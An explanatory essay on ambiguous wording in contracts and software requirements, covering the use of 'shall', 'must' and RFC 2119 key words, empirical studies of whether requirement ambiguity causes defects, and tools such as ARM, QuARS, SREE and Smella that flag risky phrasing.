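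Adams's rule reserves "shall" for imposing a duty on a party that is the subject of the sentence. A closing, the final step of a sale, is an event and can't have duties. An arbitrator is a person but hasn't signed the contract, so the contract can't impose a duty on the arbitrator. Both therefore take "must". But "The Closing must take place at Acme's offices" leaves unclear who has to arrange it. Adams offers an alternative that gives the duty to a party: "Parent shall cause the Closing to take place at Acme's offices."

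The difference between performance and obligation can decide who owns something. As Adams pointed out in a 2007 article in the *New York Law Journal*, some drafters write that Acme "agrees to assign" a patent to mean that it promises to transfer the patent later, while others mean that signing the contract transfers it. If Acme sells the patent to somebody else the next day, the first buyer may already own it under the second reading, but may have only a broken promise under the first. Drafters can avoid the ambiguity by using "shall assign" for a promise to transfer and "hereby assigns" for an immediate transfer.

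Adams devised these categories, adapting them from standard English. A judge who has never seen the manual won't know why one sentence has "shall" and the next has "must". The categories mainly help drafters, who have to decide what a sentence is for before choosing its verb.

### The "has a duty to" test

To check a "shall", the drafter replaces it with "has a duty to" and sees whether the sentence still makes sense. Adams applies this test to four wordings of a promise to cover a consultant's expenses, shortened here.

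| Original | After the substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Company shall reimburse the Consultant. | The Company has a duty to reimburse the Consultant. | Passes |
| The Consultant shall be reimbursed. | The Consultant has a duty to be reimbursed. | Fails |
| The Consultant shall be entitled to be reimbursed. | The Consultant has a duty to be entitled to be reimbursed. | Fails |
| The Consultant shall receive reimbursement. | The Consultant has a duty to receive reimbursement. | Fails |

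The three failures turn the consultant's right into a duty and leave out who pays. If the consultant works for the company through an agency, the company and the agency could each say the other owes the money.

The test also catches uses of "shall" that impose no duty. "This agreement shall be governed by New York law" fails because an agreement can't have a duty. In *Avoiding "shall" when expressing policies*, Cooney judged 44 of the 78 uses of "shall" in a publishing contract to be wrong. Many were definitions or policies that needed only the present tense. In another column for the State Bar of Michigan, Cooney shortened "the Publisher shall have the right to terminate" to "the Publisher may terminate".

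A sentence can pass the "has a duty to" test and still be wrong. Kimble's *The Many Misuses of Shall* (1992) includes the example "A child shall undergo vaccination before age six". "A child has a duty to undergo vaccination" is good English, but the duty should fall on the parents. A failed test doesn't always show how to fix the sentence. "There shall be created a Department of Plain English" could mean that the law itself creates the department or that some official has to create it.

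"Shall" can also be a problem in negative sentences. Because "no" governs "shall", "No visitor shall enter the laboratory" strictly means "No visitor has a duty to enter the laboratory", which doesn't keep anybody out. Few visitors would misunderstand it, but other wordings avoid the problem. *Once More unto the Breach* (Busk, 2017) reports that the legal writer Bryan Garner prefers "no person may". Adams's "shall not" also works, because it means "has a duty not to".

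### Obligation or condition

Adams also admits that the test misses conditions that look like obligations. In one example, Acme's customer Widgetco "shall submit any Dispute Notice ... no later than five Business Days" after Acme delivers an invoice. This condition passes the test because "Widgetco has a duty to submit any Dispute Notice" makes sense.

Suppose Acme bills Widgetco $10,000, of which $4,000 is a mistake, and Widgetco objects on the eighth business day.

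- If the sentence is an obligation, Widgetco has broken a promise and owes Acme for any loss that the three extra days caused, which may be nothing. It can still dispute the $4,000.
- If the sentence is a condition, Widgetco has lost its chance to object and owes the full $10,000.

The sentence makes more sense as a condition than as an obligation. Acme has no use for the dispute notices themselves, and a claim for damages over a late one would rarely be worth anything. The deadline is useful to Acme because it can treat the invoice as final after five days. But Adams expects that a court would probably find an obligation, because the sentence uses the language of obligation.

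Changing "shall" to "must" would not solve this. Adams rewrites the sentence to begin "In order to dispute any invoice, Widgetco must submit", and the opening phrase makes the notice a condition of disputing the invoice. A drafter could also state the consequence directly: "If Widgetco does not submit a Dispute Notice within five Business Days, it may not dispute the invoice."

A federal appeals court faced the same choice in *Howard v. Federal Crop Insurance Corporation* (1976). The Howards had insured their tobacco with a federal agency and claimed that heavy rain in 1973 had cost them more than $35,000. They plowed the stalks under to sow rye before the agency's adjuster inspected the fields. Under clause 5(f) of the policy, the stalks "shall not be destroyed until the Corporation makes an inspection". The agency refused to pay, and the trial court agreed that keeping the stalks was a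 condition of payment.

The appeals court reversed. Judge Widener noted that clause 5(b) used the words "condition precedent" (a condition that must be met before a duty arises), while clause 5(f) did not. Courts also dislike forfeitures, interpret insurance policies against the insurer, and treat doubtful words as a promise rather than a condition. Widener compared the clause with two examples from the *Restatement of Contracts*. A policy term sending disagreements to arbitrators is only a promise to arbitrate, while a term saying the loss "shall not be payable" until 60 days after the appraisers' award is a condition. Clause 5(f) had no such words about payment.

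The court sent the case back without awarding the Howards their money, and the agency could still try to show that the plowing had caused it a loss. Suppose the policies would have paid $30,000 and the missing stalks cost the agency $2,000 in extra inquiries. The agency would owe $28,000 if the clause were read as a promise and nothing if it were read as a condition.

The preference for promises is a default, like *contra proferentem*, and may not match what the drafter wanted. The agency explained that it needed standing stalks to judge how much the farmers had lost and whether the policy covered the cause, which would have been a sensible reason for a condition. Kimble thinks the court would probably have reached the same result if the clause had used "must", and suggests stating that the corporation is not liable if the insured destroys the stalks before the inspection.

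The *Restatement* recognises that a sentence can also be both a promise and a condition. A seller may promise to deliver goods by Friday, while the buyer's duty to pay depends on that delivery. A seller who delivers late then loses the price and owes damages. A drafter who wants both results should state both.

When a law provides that an official "shall" act by a certain date but gives no consequence for lateness, U.S. federal courts don't usually supply one. In *Brock v. Pierce County*, the Secretary of Labor had 120 days to decide a complaint about the misuse of grant money and took longer. The Supreme Court held that the late decision was still valid because the deadline was meant to make the Secretary act, and missing it did not end the power to decide.

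### The dispute over "shall"

Kimble traces "shall" to an old verb meaning "to owe". It later marked the future as well, and it is now rare in American English outside legal documents. Lawyers use it for too many things. Garner's list of its meanings includes "may", "will", "should" and "is entitled to".

The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the problem in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995). Under a 1988 law, if the Attorney General certifies that a federal employee who is sued was acting within the scope of the job, the United States "shall be substituted" as the defendant. Lamagno, the employee, argued that "shall" left the court no power to check the certificate. The government was immune from this claim, so the substitution would have ended the suit.

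In a footnote, the majority observed that "shall" generally means "must", but that legal writers sometimes use it for "should", "will" or even "may". It cited a rule of civil procedure under which a judge's final pretrial order "shall be modified only to prevent manifest injustice", which lets a judge change the order but doesn't require it. The Court did not rest its decision on the footnote. It found both sides' readings of the 1988 law plausible and allowed courts to review the certificate, mainly because courts can normally review such decisions and the government had an interest in the outcome.

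Rulemakers have since restyled the federal rules to remove "shall". A judge now "may modify" the pretrial order to prevent manifest injustice. The restyled rules state legal results in the present tense. For example, an appeal in a class action "does not stay proceedings" unless a judge orders otherwise. Cooney credits this style to Kimble.

Critics of "shall" disagree about what should replace it in contracts. Michèle Asprey, an Australian who wrote *Plain Language for Lawyers*, prefers "must". Garner recommends "must" for a consumer's obligations and "will" for contracts between businesses that know each other, because "will" is the ordinary American verb of promise. Adams's *Revisiting Use of "Shall" in Contract Drafting* quotes Garner's doubt that a lawyer for Ford would want to write "Ford must" over and over.

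Adams agrees that consumer contracts and statutes should drop "shall" but would keep it in business contracts. In an article for *The Australian Corporate Lawyer* (2014), he objects that each word used to replace it would have several meanings, since "will" also expresses the future and "must" also expresses conditions. The objection to "must" applies partly to Adams's own system, which uses the word both for conditions and for obligations on someone other than the subject, but there an opening phrase such as "To be reimbursed" identifies the condition.

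Garner and Adams also disagree about whether lawyers can learn to use "shall" correctly. Garner thinks that "few lawyers have the semantic acuity" to tell a correct "shall" from an incorrect one, even after hours of study. Adams answers that the rule is simple and that hardly anybody has tried teaching it. Cooney's count supports Garner's view of current practice, but it comes from one contract and can't show what training would achieve.

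Adams has a stronger argument about litigation. Busk notes that a reference work on legal terms has more than 120 pages of cases on "shall", but Adams points out that most concern statutes. As of 2014, he had never come across a dispute over a business contract in which somebody argued that "shall" meant "may" or "should". Kimble, who read a hundred cases, lists one that comes close. Under a contract between two companies, jurisdiction and venue "shall be in California", and the question was whether a party could have a lawsuit moved there from North Carolina. Adams would class that sentence as policy and write it without "shall".

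Kimble's 1992 article is more cautious about abolishing "shall" than is sometimes assumed. Kimble accepts that there is a good case for dropping the word, since a drafter forced to choose between "must" and "may" has to think. But Kimble also lists cases in which courts treated even "must" as optional, and doubts that changing the verb would reduce litigation much. As an alternative, Kimble suggests defining the verbs in the document, so that in a contract "must" marks a condition, "shall" a promise and "may" a permission. Busk similarly advises choosing "shall" or "will", defining it, and using it consistently.

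Defining these verbs seems more useful than choosing the best one. The common dispute in contracts is whether a sentence states an obligation or a condition, and changing the verb doesn't settle that unless the document also defines the verb. Even a definition may not be enough. Louisiana's *Words and phrases; how construed* makes "shall" mandatory and "may" permissive throughout the state's statutes, but it doesn't specify the consequences of failing to do something mandatory.

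### "Shall" in engineering requirements

Engineers settled on "shall", and several of their standards forbid "must". In NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or purpose, and "should" a goal. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2026), a set of course slides, teaches the same three words and tells students not to use "must". An older edition of the ISO/IEC drafting rules explains that "must" might lead readers to confuse a requirement of the standard with a legal duty from outside it. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* reserves "must" for unavoidable situations.

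Engineers also use "shall" in sentences that fail Adams's test. Under that test, "The software shall acquire data" would mean that the software has a duty, which it can't have. In a specification, the sentence states what the software has to do to comply. A contract has to separately impose the duty to supply such software on a person or company, for example with "The Supplier shall deliver software that meets the requirements in Schedule 2." Without such a sentence, a failed software test shows that the software doesn't comply, but not who has to fix it.

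NASA separates product requirements, which have the product as their subject, from personnel requirements, which name the responsible party. A sentence that begins "The operator shall" usually describes how people will use the product, so it belongs in a different document.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, took the opposite approach to "must". Its standards appear in a numbered series called RFCs. In RFC 2119, Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined three levels:

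- MUST, SHALL and REQUIRED mark an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD and RECOMMENDED allow exceptions for valid reasons, once the reader has weighed the consequences.
- MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the reader.

The table compares these definitions with the other conventions.

| Word | Adams | NASA and IEEE | Bradner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall | Duty of a party that is the subject | Requirement | Same as MUST |
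| Must | Obligation on someone else, or a condition | Not for requirements (IEEE) | Absolute requirement |
| Will | Policy about an uncertain future event | Statement of fact | No special meaning |
| Should | Not in the reference chart | Goal (NASA) | Required unless there is a valid reason not to |

Bradner noted that writers "often" capitalize the key words, which left it unclear whether a lowercase "must" had the special meaning. The document itself has this problem. Bradner warns that the key words "must be used with care and sparingly", that writers "MUST only" use them where they are needed for programs to work together or to prevent harm, and that writers "must not" use them to impose a particular method. A reader could wonder whether the lowercase warnings were weaker than the capitalized one.

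RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), narrowed the rule twenty years later by giving the words their special meanings only when they are in capitals. In lowercase they keep their ordinary English meanings, so a lowercase "must" can still express a requirement. So can a sentence with no key word. The IETF's steering group, the IESG (2025), gives the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", which requires the client to send two line-ending characters. A tool that counts only MUSTs in capitals would miss this requirement.

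SHOULD is harder to apply because the reader has to know what counts as a valid reason for ignoring it. Given only the rule that a server SHOULD encrypt its logs, one programmer may skip encryption to save time, while another may think only a technical obstacle would justify skipping it. The IESG therefore asks authors to explain what happens if the reader doesn't follow the advice. It also discourages using SHOULD merely to avoid committing to MUST.

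MAY gives one side a choice but can create a duty for the other. If a sender MAY include a photo in a message, every receiving program has to handle messages with and without photos. Bradner's definition of MAY includes this duty. *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability* (Thomson, 2025), a draft, proposes making MUST the only key word. Each MAY would become a MUST for the programs that have to handle the choice. Thomson also found that SHALL is already much rarer than MUST, with 810 uses against 17,327 in 644 recent RFCs that cite the definitions.

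Thomson calls MAY NOT "undefined and confusing" but found it in several RFCs, including a recent one. "The server MAY NOT reply" could forbid a reply or permit the server to stay silent, depending on whether "not" applies to "may" or to "reply". Writing "MUST NOT reply" for the first meaning and "MAY omit the reply" for the second avoids the ambiguity.

### Missing actors in passive sentences

A passive sentence can leave out the person who has to act. Kimble's example is the rule "All dogs shall be kept on a leash". If someone walks a friend's dog without a leash, the rule doesn't show whether the walker or the owner has broken it.

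The clause in *Howard* also doesn't name who must not destroy the stalks. Both sides assumed it meant the farmers, who had plowed them under. If a neighbor had destroyed them by mistake, the agency could have argued that the farmers had to keep the stalks safe, and the farmers could have answered that they had destroyed nothing. "The insured shall not destroy the stalks" would have favored the farmers in that case.

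When a specification doesn't say who must do something, usually nobody does it. Suppose a requirement reads "Customer records shall be backed up every night". The database team expects the operations team to do it, and the operations team expects the database to do it automatically. Both teams can believe they have followed the document, and a tester doesn't know which part of the system to test. Gause listed not knowing who is responsible for what among the main sources of requirements failure.

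Requirements guides therefore recommend naming the actor. LSU teaches the pattern "WHO shall WHAT", and NASA's version is "responsible party shall perform such and such". The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, has 42 rules. The second is to use the active voice, and the third is to use an appropriate subject and verb.

A sentence in the active voice can still leave out who must act. "The Consultant shall receive reimbursement", for example, doesn't name who pays. Kimble tolerates the passive sentence "The employee shall be paid $40,000 a year" because only the employer could owe the salary, though he prefers to name the employer. To check a sentence, a reviewer can ask several readers who would be at fault if the act did not happen. The sentence is ambiguous if they name different people, and it is missing information if they can't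 name anyone.

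## Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Readers may all interpret a requirement the same way even though its wording allows two meanings. Chantree and colleagues (2006) call this kind of ambiguity innocuous. An ambiguity is nocuous if readers interpret it differently or recognise it as likely to mislead.

A nocuous ambiguity is acknowledged when readers notice that a sentence has two readings, and they can then ask the author about it. It is unacknowledged when each reader sees only one reading, but not all of them see the same one, so nobody knows to ask. This happens whenever unconscious disambiguation leads two people to different meanings.

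Under these definitions, whether a text is ambiguous depends on the group of people reading it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a requirement that customers, analysts and programmers all read the same way because they know the field. A translator who later works on the user manual without knowing the field may read it differently. If so, the requirement is innocuous for the project team but nocuous for a group that includes the translator.

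### A vote on 138 phrases

To find out which ambiguities readers interpret differently, Chantree and colleagues collected 138 phrases with coordination ambiguity from requirements documents. In "architectural components and connectors", for example, "architectural" may describe only the components (the narrow reading) or the connectors too (the wide reading). In four surveys, 17 computing professionals classified each phrase as wide, narrow or ambiguous.

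Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, give a rule for turning such votes into a verdict. The certainty of a reading is the share of all judges who chose it:

c(I) = n(I) / N

Here n(I) is the number of judges who chose reading I, and N is the total number of judges, including those who answered "ambiguous". The phrase is nocuous at a threshold τ if no reading has a certainty above τ. The table shows the rule applied to two phrases from the study and to an invented vote of 9, 5 and 3.

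| Phrase | Wide | Narrow | Ambiguous | Highest certainty | At τ = 50% | At τ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| security and privacy requirements | 12 | 1 | 4 | 12/17 = 71% | Innocuous | Innocuous |
| Invented phrase | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9/17 = 53% | Innocuous | Nocuous |
| electrical characteristics and interface | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4/17 = 24% | Nocuous | Nocuous |

The threshold reflects how much disagreement a project can tolerate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system needs a stricter threshold than a cookbook does. At a threshold of 75%, even "security and privacy requirements" would count as nocuous.

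High certainty shows that readers agree with each other, but not necessarily with the author. A vote among the engineers who programmed the pump shutdown would have classed that requirement as innocuous, although the reading they shared was dangerous. The vote is safer if the group includes somebody who knows what the client wants.

### Predicting the vote

Few projects can ask 17 people about every "and". Chantree and colleagues therefore looked for heuristics, rough clues that a program can use to predict how people will vote. Most of the clues come from how often words occur together in the British National Corpus, a large collection of general English:

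- If writers often join the two nouns with "and", as in "men and women", the nouns probably form a unit, which favors the wide reading of "old men and women".
- If the two nouns tend to appear in similar contexts, that also favors the wide reading.
- If the modifier occurs with the nearer noun much more often than with the other, that favors the narrow reading. "Hard" goes with "disks" far more often than with "printers", so "hard disks and printers" probably doesn't mean hard printers.
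- If the two words share an ending, as in "automatic loading and saving", that favors the wide reading.

Each clue predicts poorly alone, and the program works well only when it combines several. In 2010, Yang and colleagues added two more: word frequencies in the requirements document itself, and similarity of meaning according to WordNet, a database of word relationships. They then trained a classifier on the 17 judges' votes to weigh the clues.

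The classifier's accuracy averaged more than 75% across the thresholds tested. To show how much of this came from the clues, Yang and colleagues compared it with two trivial programs, one that calls every phrase nocuous and one that calls every phrase innocuous. At a threshold of about 58%, half the phrases were nocuous, so each trivial program was right half the time, and the classifier did about 21 percentage points better. At very high or very low thresholds, the classifier did no better than the best trivial program, which was almost always right because nearly all the phrases belonged to one class. *Automatic Detection of Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, Willis and de Roeck, 2010) describes a prototype that uses the method to pick out the risky phrases in a whole document.

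### Pronouns and the adjustable threshold

In 2011 Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to pronouns. They took 200 cases from 11 requirements documents and asked 38 computing professionals what the pronouns referred to. Each case received at least 13 answers. In "Supervisors may only modify tasks they supervise to the agents they supervise", 12 of 13 judges took "they" to mean the supervisors. In "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven took "it" to mean the schema and six the system behavior.

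The classifier uses 17 clues, such as whether a noun agrees with the pronoun in number and how close the two are. It labels each possible antecedent as a likely favorite, questionable or unlikely, and generally flags a pronoun unless there is one clear favorite. Yang and colleagues made it more cautious by discounting its low-confidence labels. At a threshold of 80%, this raised recall from 85% to 98% and lowered precision only from 58% to 56%.

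The table shows the cautious version. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Threshold | Pronouns that are nocuous | Precision | Recall | Pronouns flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 95% | about 79 |
| 70% | 33% | 44% | 98% | about 148 |
| 80% | 48% | 56% | 98% | about 167 |
| 90% | 62.5% | 67% | 98% | about 183 |
| 100% | 80% | 82% | 99% | about 194 |

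The classifier saves the most work at a low threshold, where a reviewer has to check fewer than half the pronouns. But a 50% threshold passes any pronoun that a bare majority of readers interpret the same way, even if four in ten understand it differently. A safety-critical project would want a stricter threshold, but then the reviewer has to check nearly every pronoun. A team short of time could start with a low threshold, fix the pronouns that divide readers most, and then raise the threshold. In one passage, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high threshold, but by their own definition that would give the reviewer the longest list first.

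A divided vote also doesn't always mean that people would act differently. In one case, a program writes table data to a text file and sends the file to a remote site, "where it is loaded into the destination database". About half the judges took "it" to mean the data and half the file. Loading the file loads the data, so a programmer would probably write the same code on either reading. In another case, a program checks "the CCSDS parameters" and "stores these parameters if they are valid". The judges split seven to seven between two phrases that name the same parameters. To handle such cases, Yang and colleagues had their program group phrases that refer to the same thing before counting votes.

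The judges also saw only a sentence or two of each document. Seven of 13 could not decide what "it" meant in a description of an identifier called L1ID, but the paragraph's heading was "L1ID", which might have settled the question. Some pronouns that count as nocuous in this study would therefore be clear to someone reading the whole document.

### A cancelled project with ambiguous requirements

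Correctly predicting that readers will disagree does not show that the disagreement will cause harm. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) investigated whether it does in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, a study of a Dutch project to build a complex data-processing system. The project had used more than 40,000 hours, against an estimate of 10,000, when it was cancelled in May 2009. Independent testers had found over 100 blocking faults, and the contractor thought that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

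The requirements were ambiguous. Three experienced professionals from outside the project wrote down how they understood a sample of 102 of the 279 requirements, then compared their answers. They agreed on 36, had two interpretations of 41 and three of the other 25. The 66 they disagreed on were nocuous for this panel. A parser found an average of 33 grammatical structures per requirement, even with the count capped at 50.

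The researchers next checked whether ambiguity had caused harm by examining 40 of 109 blocking or urgent issues. They chose five that looked likely to involve ambiguity and picked the other 35 at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the program satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the conflict. They excluded cases where the testers and the contractor understood the requirement the same way but the testers preferred a different design.

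Only one of the 40 issues met these conditions. The requirement was that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found them too slow. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the budget overrun. "Reasonable" is vague rather than ambiguous, so if vagueness doesn't count, ambiguity caused none of the 40 issues.

Of the other 39, the contractor accepted 27 as faults in the program. Some of these could still have come from ambiguity, because a programmer who had misread a requirement might admit the mistake when a tester explained the other reading. De Bruijn and Dekkers checked 13 of the 27 for this and found no such case. Nine of them were not based on any requirement, and the contractor had accepted them because the complaints seemed fair.

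The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. It held workshops with the customer, budgeted at 180 hours, and wrote an elaborate design. The project's records don't show how much of the 30,000-hour overrun went into further clarification, so ambiguity may have caused part of it. The testers had little contact with the developers and worked from the original requirements, which makes the small number of conflicting interpretations more surprising.

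De Bruijn and Dekkers also rewrote five of the ambiguous requirements, which took about half a day. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, and the panel then agreed on four of the five. The fifth still contained a vague word, and making it precise would have forced the contractor to use a specific solution. If about 65% of all 279 requirements needed rewriting, the work would have taken around 18 working days, plus the time to check each new version with the customer. This is comparable to the time planned for the workshops, but the rewriting would have prevented few of the faults that the testers found.

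### Forty projects, and a search for unnoticed ambiguities

Philippo and colleagues (2013) reached a similar result with more projects. Across 40 industrial projects, they found no correlation between how ambiguous the requirements were and how well the project went. In a sample that size, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a weaker one. Teams with unclear requirements may also have spent more time clarifying them, which would hide the effect.

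*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) also traced the causes of 100 defects in a successful project with 205 requirements. Ambiguous requirements had caused three of them, all cheap to repair.

Ribeiro objects that random samples can miss a rare but expensive ambiguity. Suppose one of the Dutch project's 109 serious issues had been a disaster caused by ambiguity, but wasn't among the five that looked suspicious. The researchers picked 35 of the other 104 at random, so they would have had only about a one in three chance of examining it.

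In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) therefore tried to disprove the earlier findings. They searched for "persistent" ambiguities, which people tend not to notice and so are unlikely to discuss. These included a misplaced "only", an unclear "this" or "they", an "if not" that could refer to either of two conditions, and plurals that could mean a group or each of its members.

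Ribeiro searched the specifications of three finished projects at one company, 12,054 requirements in all, for words that often signal ambiguity, and found about 3,000 instances. Ribeiro discarded far-fetched readings and ambiguities that the engineers had evidently discussed or could settle from their knowledge of the business. Only 18 were left, an average of one every 15 pages. Eleven involved words such as "this", six involved plurals and one involved a modifier.

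The chief requirements engineers had time to review only four of these ambiguities, so Ribeiro started with the ones that seemed most likely to do damage. One ambiguous plural affected the maximum size of a data structure. A "this" in the same project had five possible meanings and affected how a process worked. None of the engineers had noticed the ambiguity they were shown. Each reported that the whole team had understood the sentence the same way, and none knew of any costly damage.

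This is stronger evidence than another random sample, because Ribeiro and Berry looked where they expected to find problems. Still, 14 of the 18 ambiguities went unreviewed, and only one person judged which were the most dangerous. The reports of agreement also rely on the memories of engineers who hadn't known there was anything to disagree about.

The search covered only some kinds of ambiguity. Ribeiro left out words with several meanings, assuming that people are aware of them and would have resolved them in discussion. The dispute over "chicken" in *Frigaliment* casts doubt on that assumption. A search for words like "this" and "all" would also have missed requirements like the pump one, which are ambiguous only to somebody who knows the field.

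### When agreement can be expected

Ribeiro and Berry attribute their result to the company's thorough process. Its teams of 5 to 15 people knew the business, discussed the requirements throughout the project and had enough time to finish them before development began. Under those conditions, people can share an interpretation without noticing that another is possible. The Dutch contractor had less shared knowledge and made up for it with workshops.

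These studies suggest that the number of ambiguous sentences in a specification is a poor predictor of the number of expensive faults, at least when readers know the same business and can question each other or the client. A manager of such a project could reasonably decline to pay for removing every ambiguity. But the discussions may be why so little went wrong, and the studies don't show that the team could have skipped them.

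The conclusion also depends on readers knowing they need to ask. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a visibly poor document makes people check what it means, while one that looks well written may give them false confidence. They did not test this, but if they are right, a few ambiguities in a polished specification could do more harm than many in a bad one.

Contracts often lack the conditions that protected these software teams. The parties may come from different trades, as in *Frigaliment*. Once money depends on a clause, each party has a reason to prefer the reading that favors it, so they can end up disputing a clause that both understood in the same way when they signed. A vote among disinterested readers would not predict such a dispute. The studies also don't establish whether a machine that carries out a text shares enough of the writer's background to choose the same reading.

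The evidence is weakest on rare disasters. Researchers have traced the effects of ambiguity in detail in only five projects, which are the Dutch project, Philippo's project and Ribeiro's three. Even if ambiguity caused a catastrophe in one project out of ten, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none in five projects (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Ribeiro therefore recommends a thorough search for persistent ambiguities in systems such as nuclear power plants, where a single misreading could kill people, even though the search found nothing costly in the three projects studied.

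## Tools that flag weak phrases and risky wording

Ribeiro looked for persistent ambiguities by searching for words that often cause them, then discarded nearly all the instances found. Programs have automated this search since the 1990s, but a person still has to decide which instances matter. The programs described here date from 1997 to 2023. Newer detectors use large language models.

### Searching for listed phrases

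NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed an early example, the Automated Requirements Measurement (ARM) tool, to help project managers judge the quality of a specification. ARM reads a document line by line and counts words and phrases from fixed lists. *Writing Effective Requirements Specifications* (Wilson, 1997) explains what the main lists are for.

| Class | Purpose of the words | Sample entries |
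|---|---|---|
| Imperatives | Command that the system must provide something | "shall", "must" |
| Continuances | Follow an imperative and introduce further details | "and", a colon |
| Options | Let the developer choose | "may" |
| Weak phrases | Leave room for several interpretations | "adequate", "as appropriate", "as a minimum" |

In one of Wilson's examples, a system "shall have the capability to generate reports" with detailed and summary information about maintenance, including "at a minimum" three lettered schedules. ARM records one requirement with two continuances ("and" and the colon) and two weak phrases ("capability to" and "at a minimum"), plus three more requirements one level down. It doesn't detect the ambiguity about whether the detailed and summary information can go in one report or need separate reports.

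NASA staff ran ARM on more than 50 specifications, looked for unusual totals and then read the documents that seemed poor. They found long, overloaded sentences and careless switching between "will", "shall" and "should". The totals were hard to interpret. Continuances usually indicated good organization, but a very large number could mean the requirements were too complicated. Work on ARM had stopped by 2011. Carlson and Laplante (2014) rebuilt its functions in *The NASA automated requirements measurement tool* as a benchmark for later research.

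QuARS, the Quality Analyzer for Requirements Specifications, reports individual sentences and highlights the suspicious words. In *Language and communication problems in formalization*, Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini tried it on 39 requirements for a steam boiler controller and checked each flag by hand. Researchers had used the same text in 1995 to compare formal methods.

| Class | Flagged wording | Requirements flagged | Judged ambiguous |
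|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | "as soon as", "then", "after" | 10 | 9 |
| Vagueness | "satisfactory", "appropriate" | 4 | 3 |
| Weakness | "can" | 8 | 2 |
| Quantifiers | "each" | 7 | 1 |
| Disjunction | "or" | 9 | 1 |
| Total | | 38 | 16 |

The precision was 42%, and two further classes produced only false alarms. The temporal flags were the most useful. For example, the program must change mode "as soon as" somebody has repaired the water sensor, which could mean at its next step or at some later time.

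Some of the 16 are debatable. "Satisfactory" is vague rather than ambiguous, though most of these tools look for both. The flagged "each" appears in a description of lines "connecting each physical unit with the control unit". Fantechi and colleagues think each unit might have its own control unit, but "the control unit" suggests there is only one.

QuARS doesn't check for attachment or coordination ambiguity, so it would pass "The system shall notify users with the mobile app".

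Tjong and Berry designed SREE, published in 2013, to find every defect within a narrow range. Ferrari, Gori and colleagues describe its ten word lists in *Detecting Requirements Defects with NLP Patterns*. The list of quantifiers includes "all", "any" and "several". Another list contains 11,287 plural nouns, because a statement about "printers" may apply to each printer or to all of them together. SREE only matches words and doesn't analyze grammar, since a mistake in the analysis could hide a defect.

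A word list can include every English pronoun and conjunction, because their number is limited, but it can't include every adjective. When Ferrari and colleagues applied SREE's lists to railway requirements, the lists matched "normal" and "maximum" but missed "abnormal", "jolty" and "uneven". A list also can't match a word that the writer left out. *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, the documentation for a program that checks a simplified form of technical English, notes that the program finds contractions but not omitted words.

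### Adding grammar

A tool can avoid some false alarms by using a tagger, a program that labels each word's part of speech, such as noun, verb or adjective. The adjective "light" is vague, but the noun can mean a lamp, so the tool can ignore "lights" in a requirement about yellow stop lights. Lemmatization reduces words to their dictionary forms, so one entry for "be" matches "is" and "were". It still keeps "useful", which is open to interpretation, separate from "use".

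A tool can also use grammar to search for patterns instead of particular words. Ferrari and colleagues describe a passive as a form of an auxiliary verb, an optional "not" or adverb, and a past participle. Their pattern for an unclear pronoun is two or more noun phrases followed by a pronoun. This pattern catches a sentence in which a system sends a message to a receiver and "it" replies. But it also flags a requirement that trains on automatically controlled stretches of track continue to "their" destinations, where "their" must refer to the trains because stretches of track don't have destinations.

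A program needs some knowledge of the document's subject to dismiss that second flag. Chantree's clues for coordination ambiguity came from a collection of general English texts, which may contain little about railway signals. In 2021, Ezzini and colleagues instead built collections from Wikipedia articles on each document's subject, which made their program better at detecting coordination and attachment ambiguity.

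### Requirements smells

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a visible feature of code, such as duplicated passages, that suggests a problem but does not prove there is one. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to specifications. A requirements smell is a wording pattern that often, but not always, signals a defect. It must have a specific location in the text, so the phrase "as far as possible" is a smell, but incompleteness is not.

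The tool Smella looks for eight smells. The test covered about 266,000 words of mostly German requirements from the carmaker Daimler, a chemical company, a web developer and student teams. For each smell, the table shows how often a sample of the flags fitted the definition and how many flags Smella raised in total.

| Smell | Example | Precision | Flags in all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly" | 96% | 473 |
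| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "almost always" | 81% | 68 |
| Loopholes | "as far as possible" | 72% | 1,081 |
| Non-verifiable terms | "sufficient" | 70% | 260 |
| Superlatives | "highest" | 49% | 299 |
| Comparatives | "more exact" | 48% | 1,039 |
| Negative statements | "must not" | 33% | 1,657 |
| Vague pronouns | "which" | 26% | 6,731 |

The reported precision of 59% is the unweighted average for the eight smells, so the 68 flags for ambiguous adverbs and adjectives count as much as the 6,731 for pronouns. Of the 616 flags in the sample, 48% were correct. If each smell's precision in the sample holds for all its flags, precision for the whole collection is about 38%, because more than half the flags are for pronouns, which have below-average precision.

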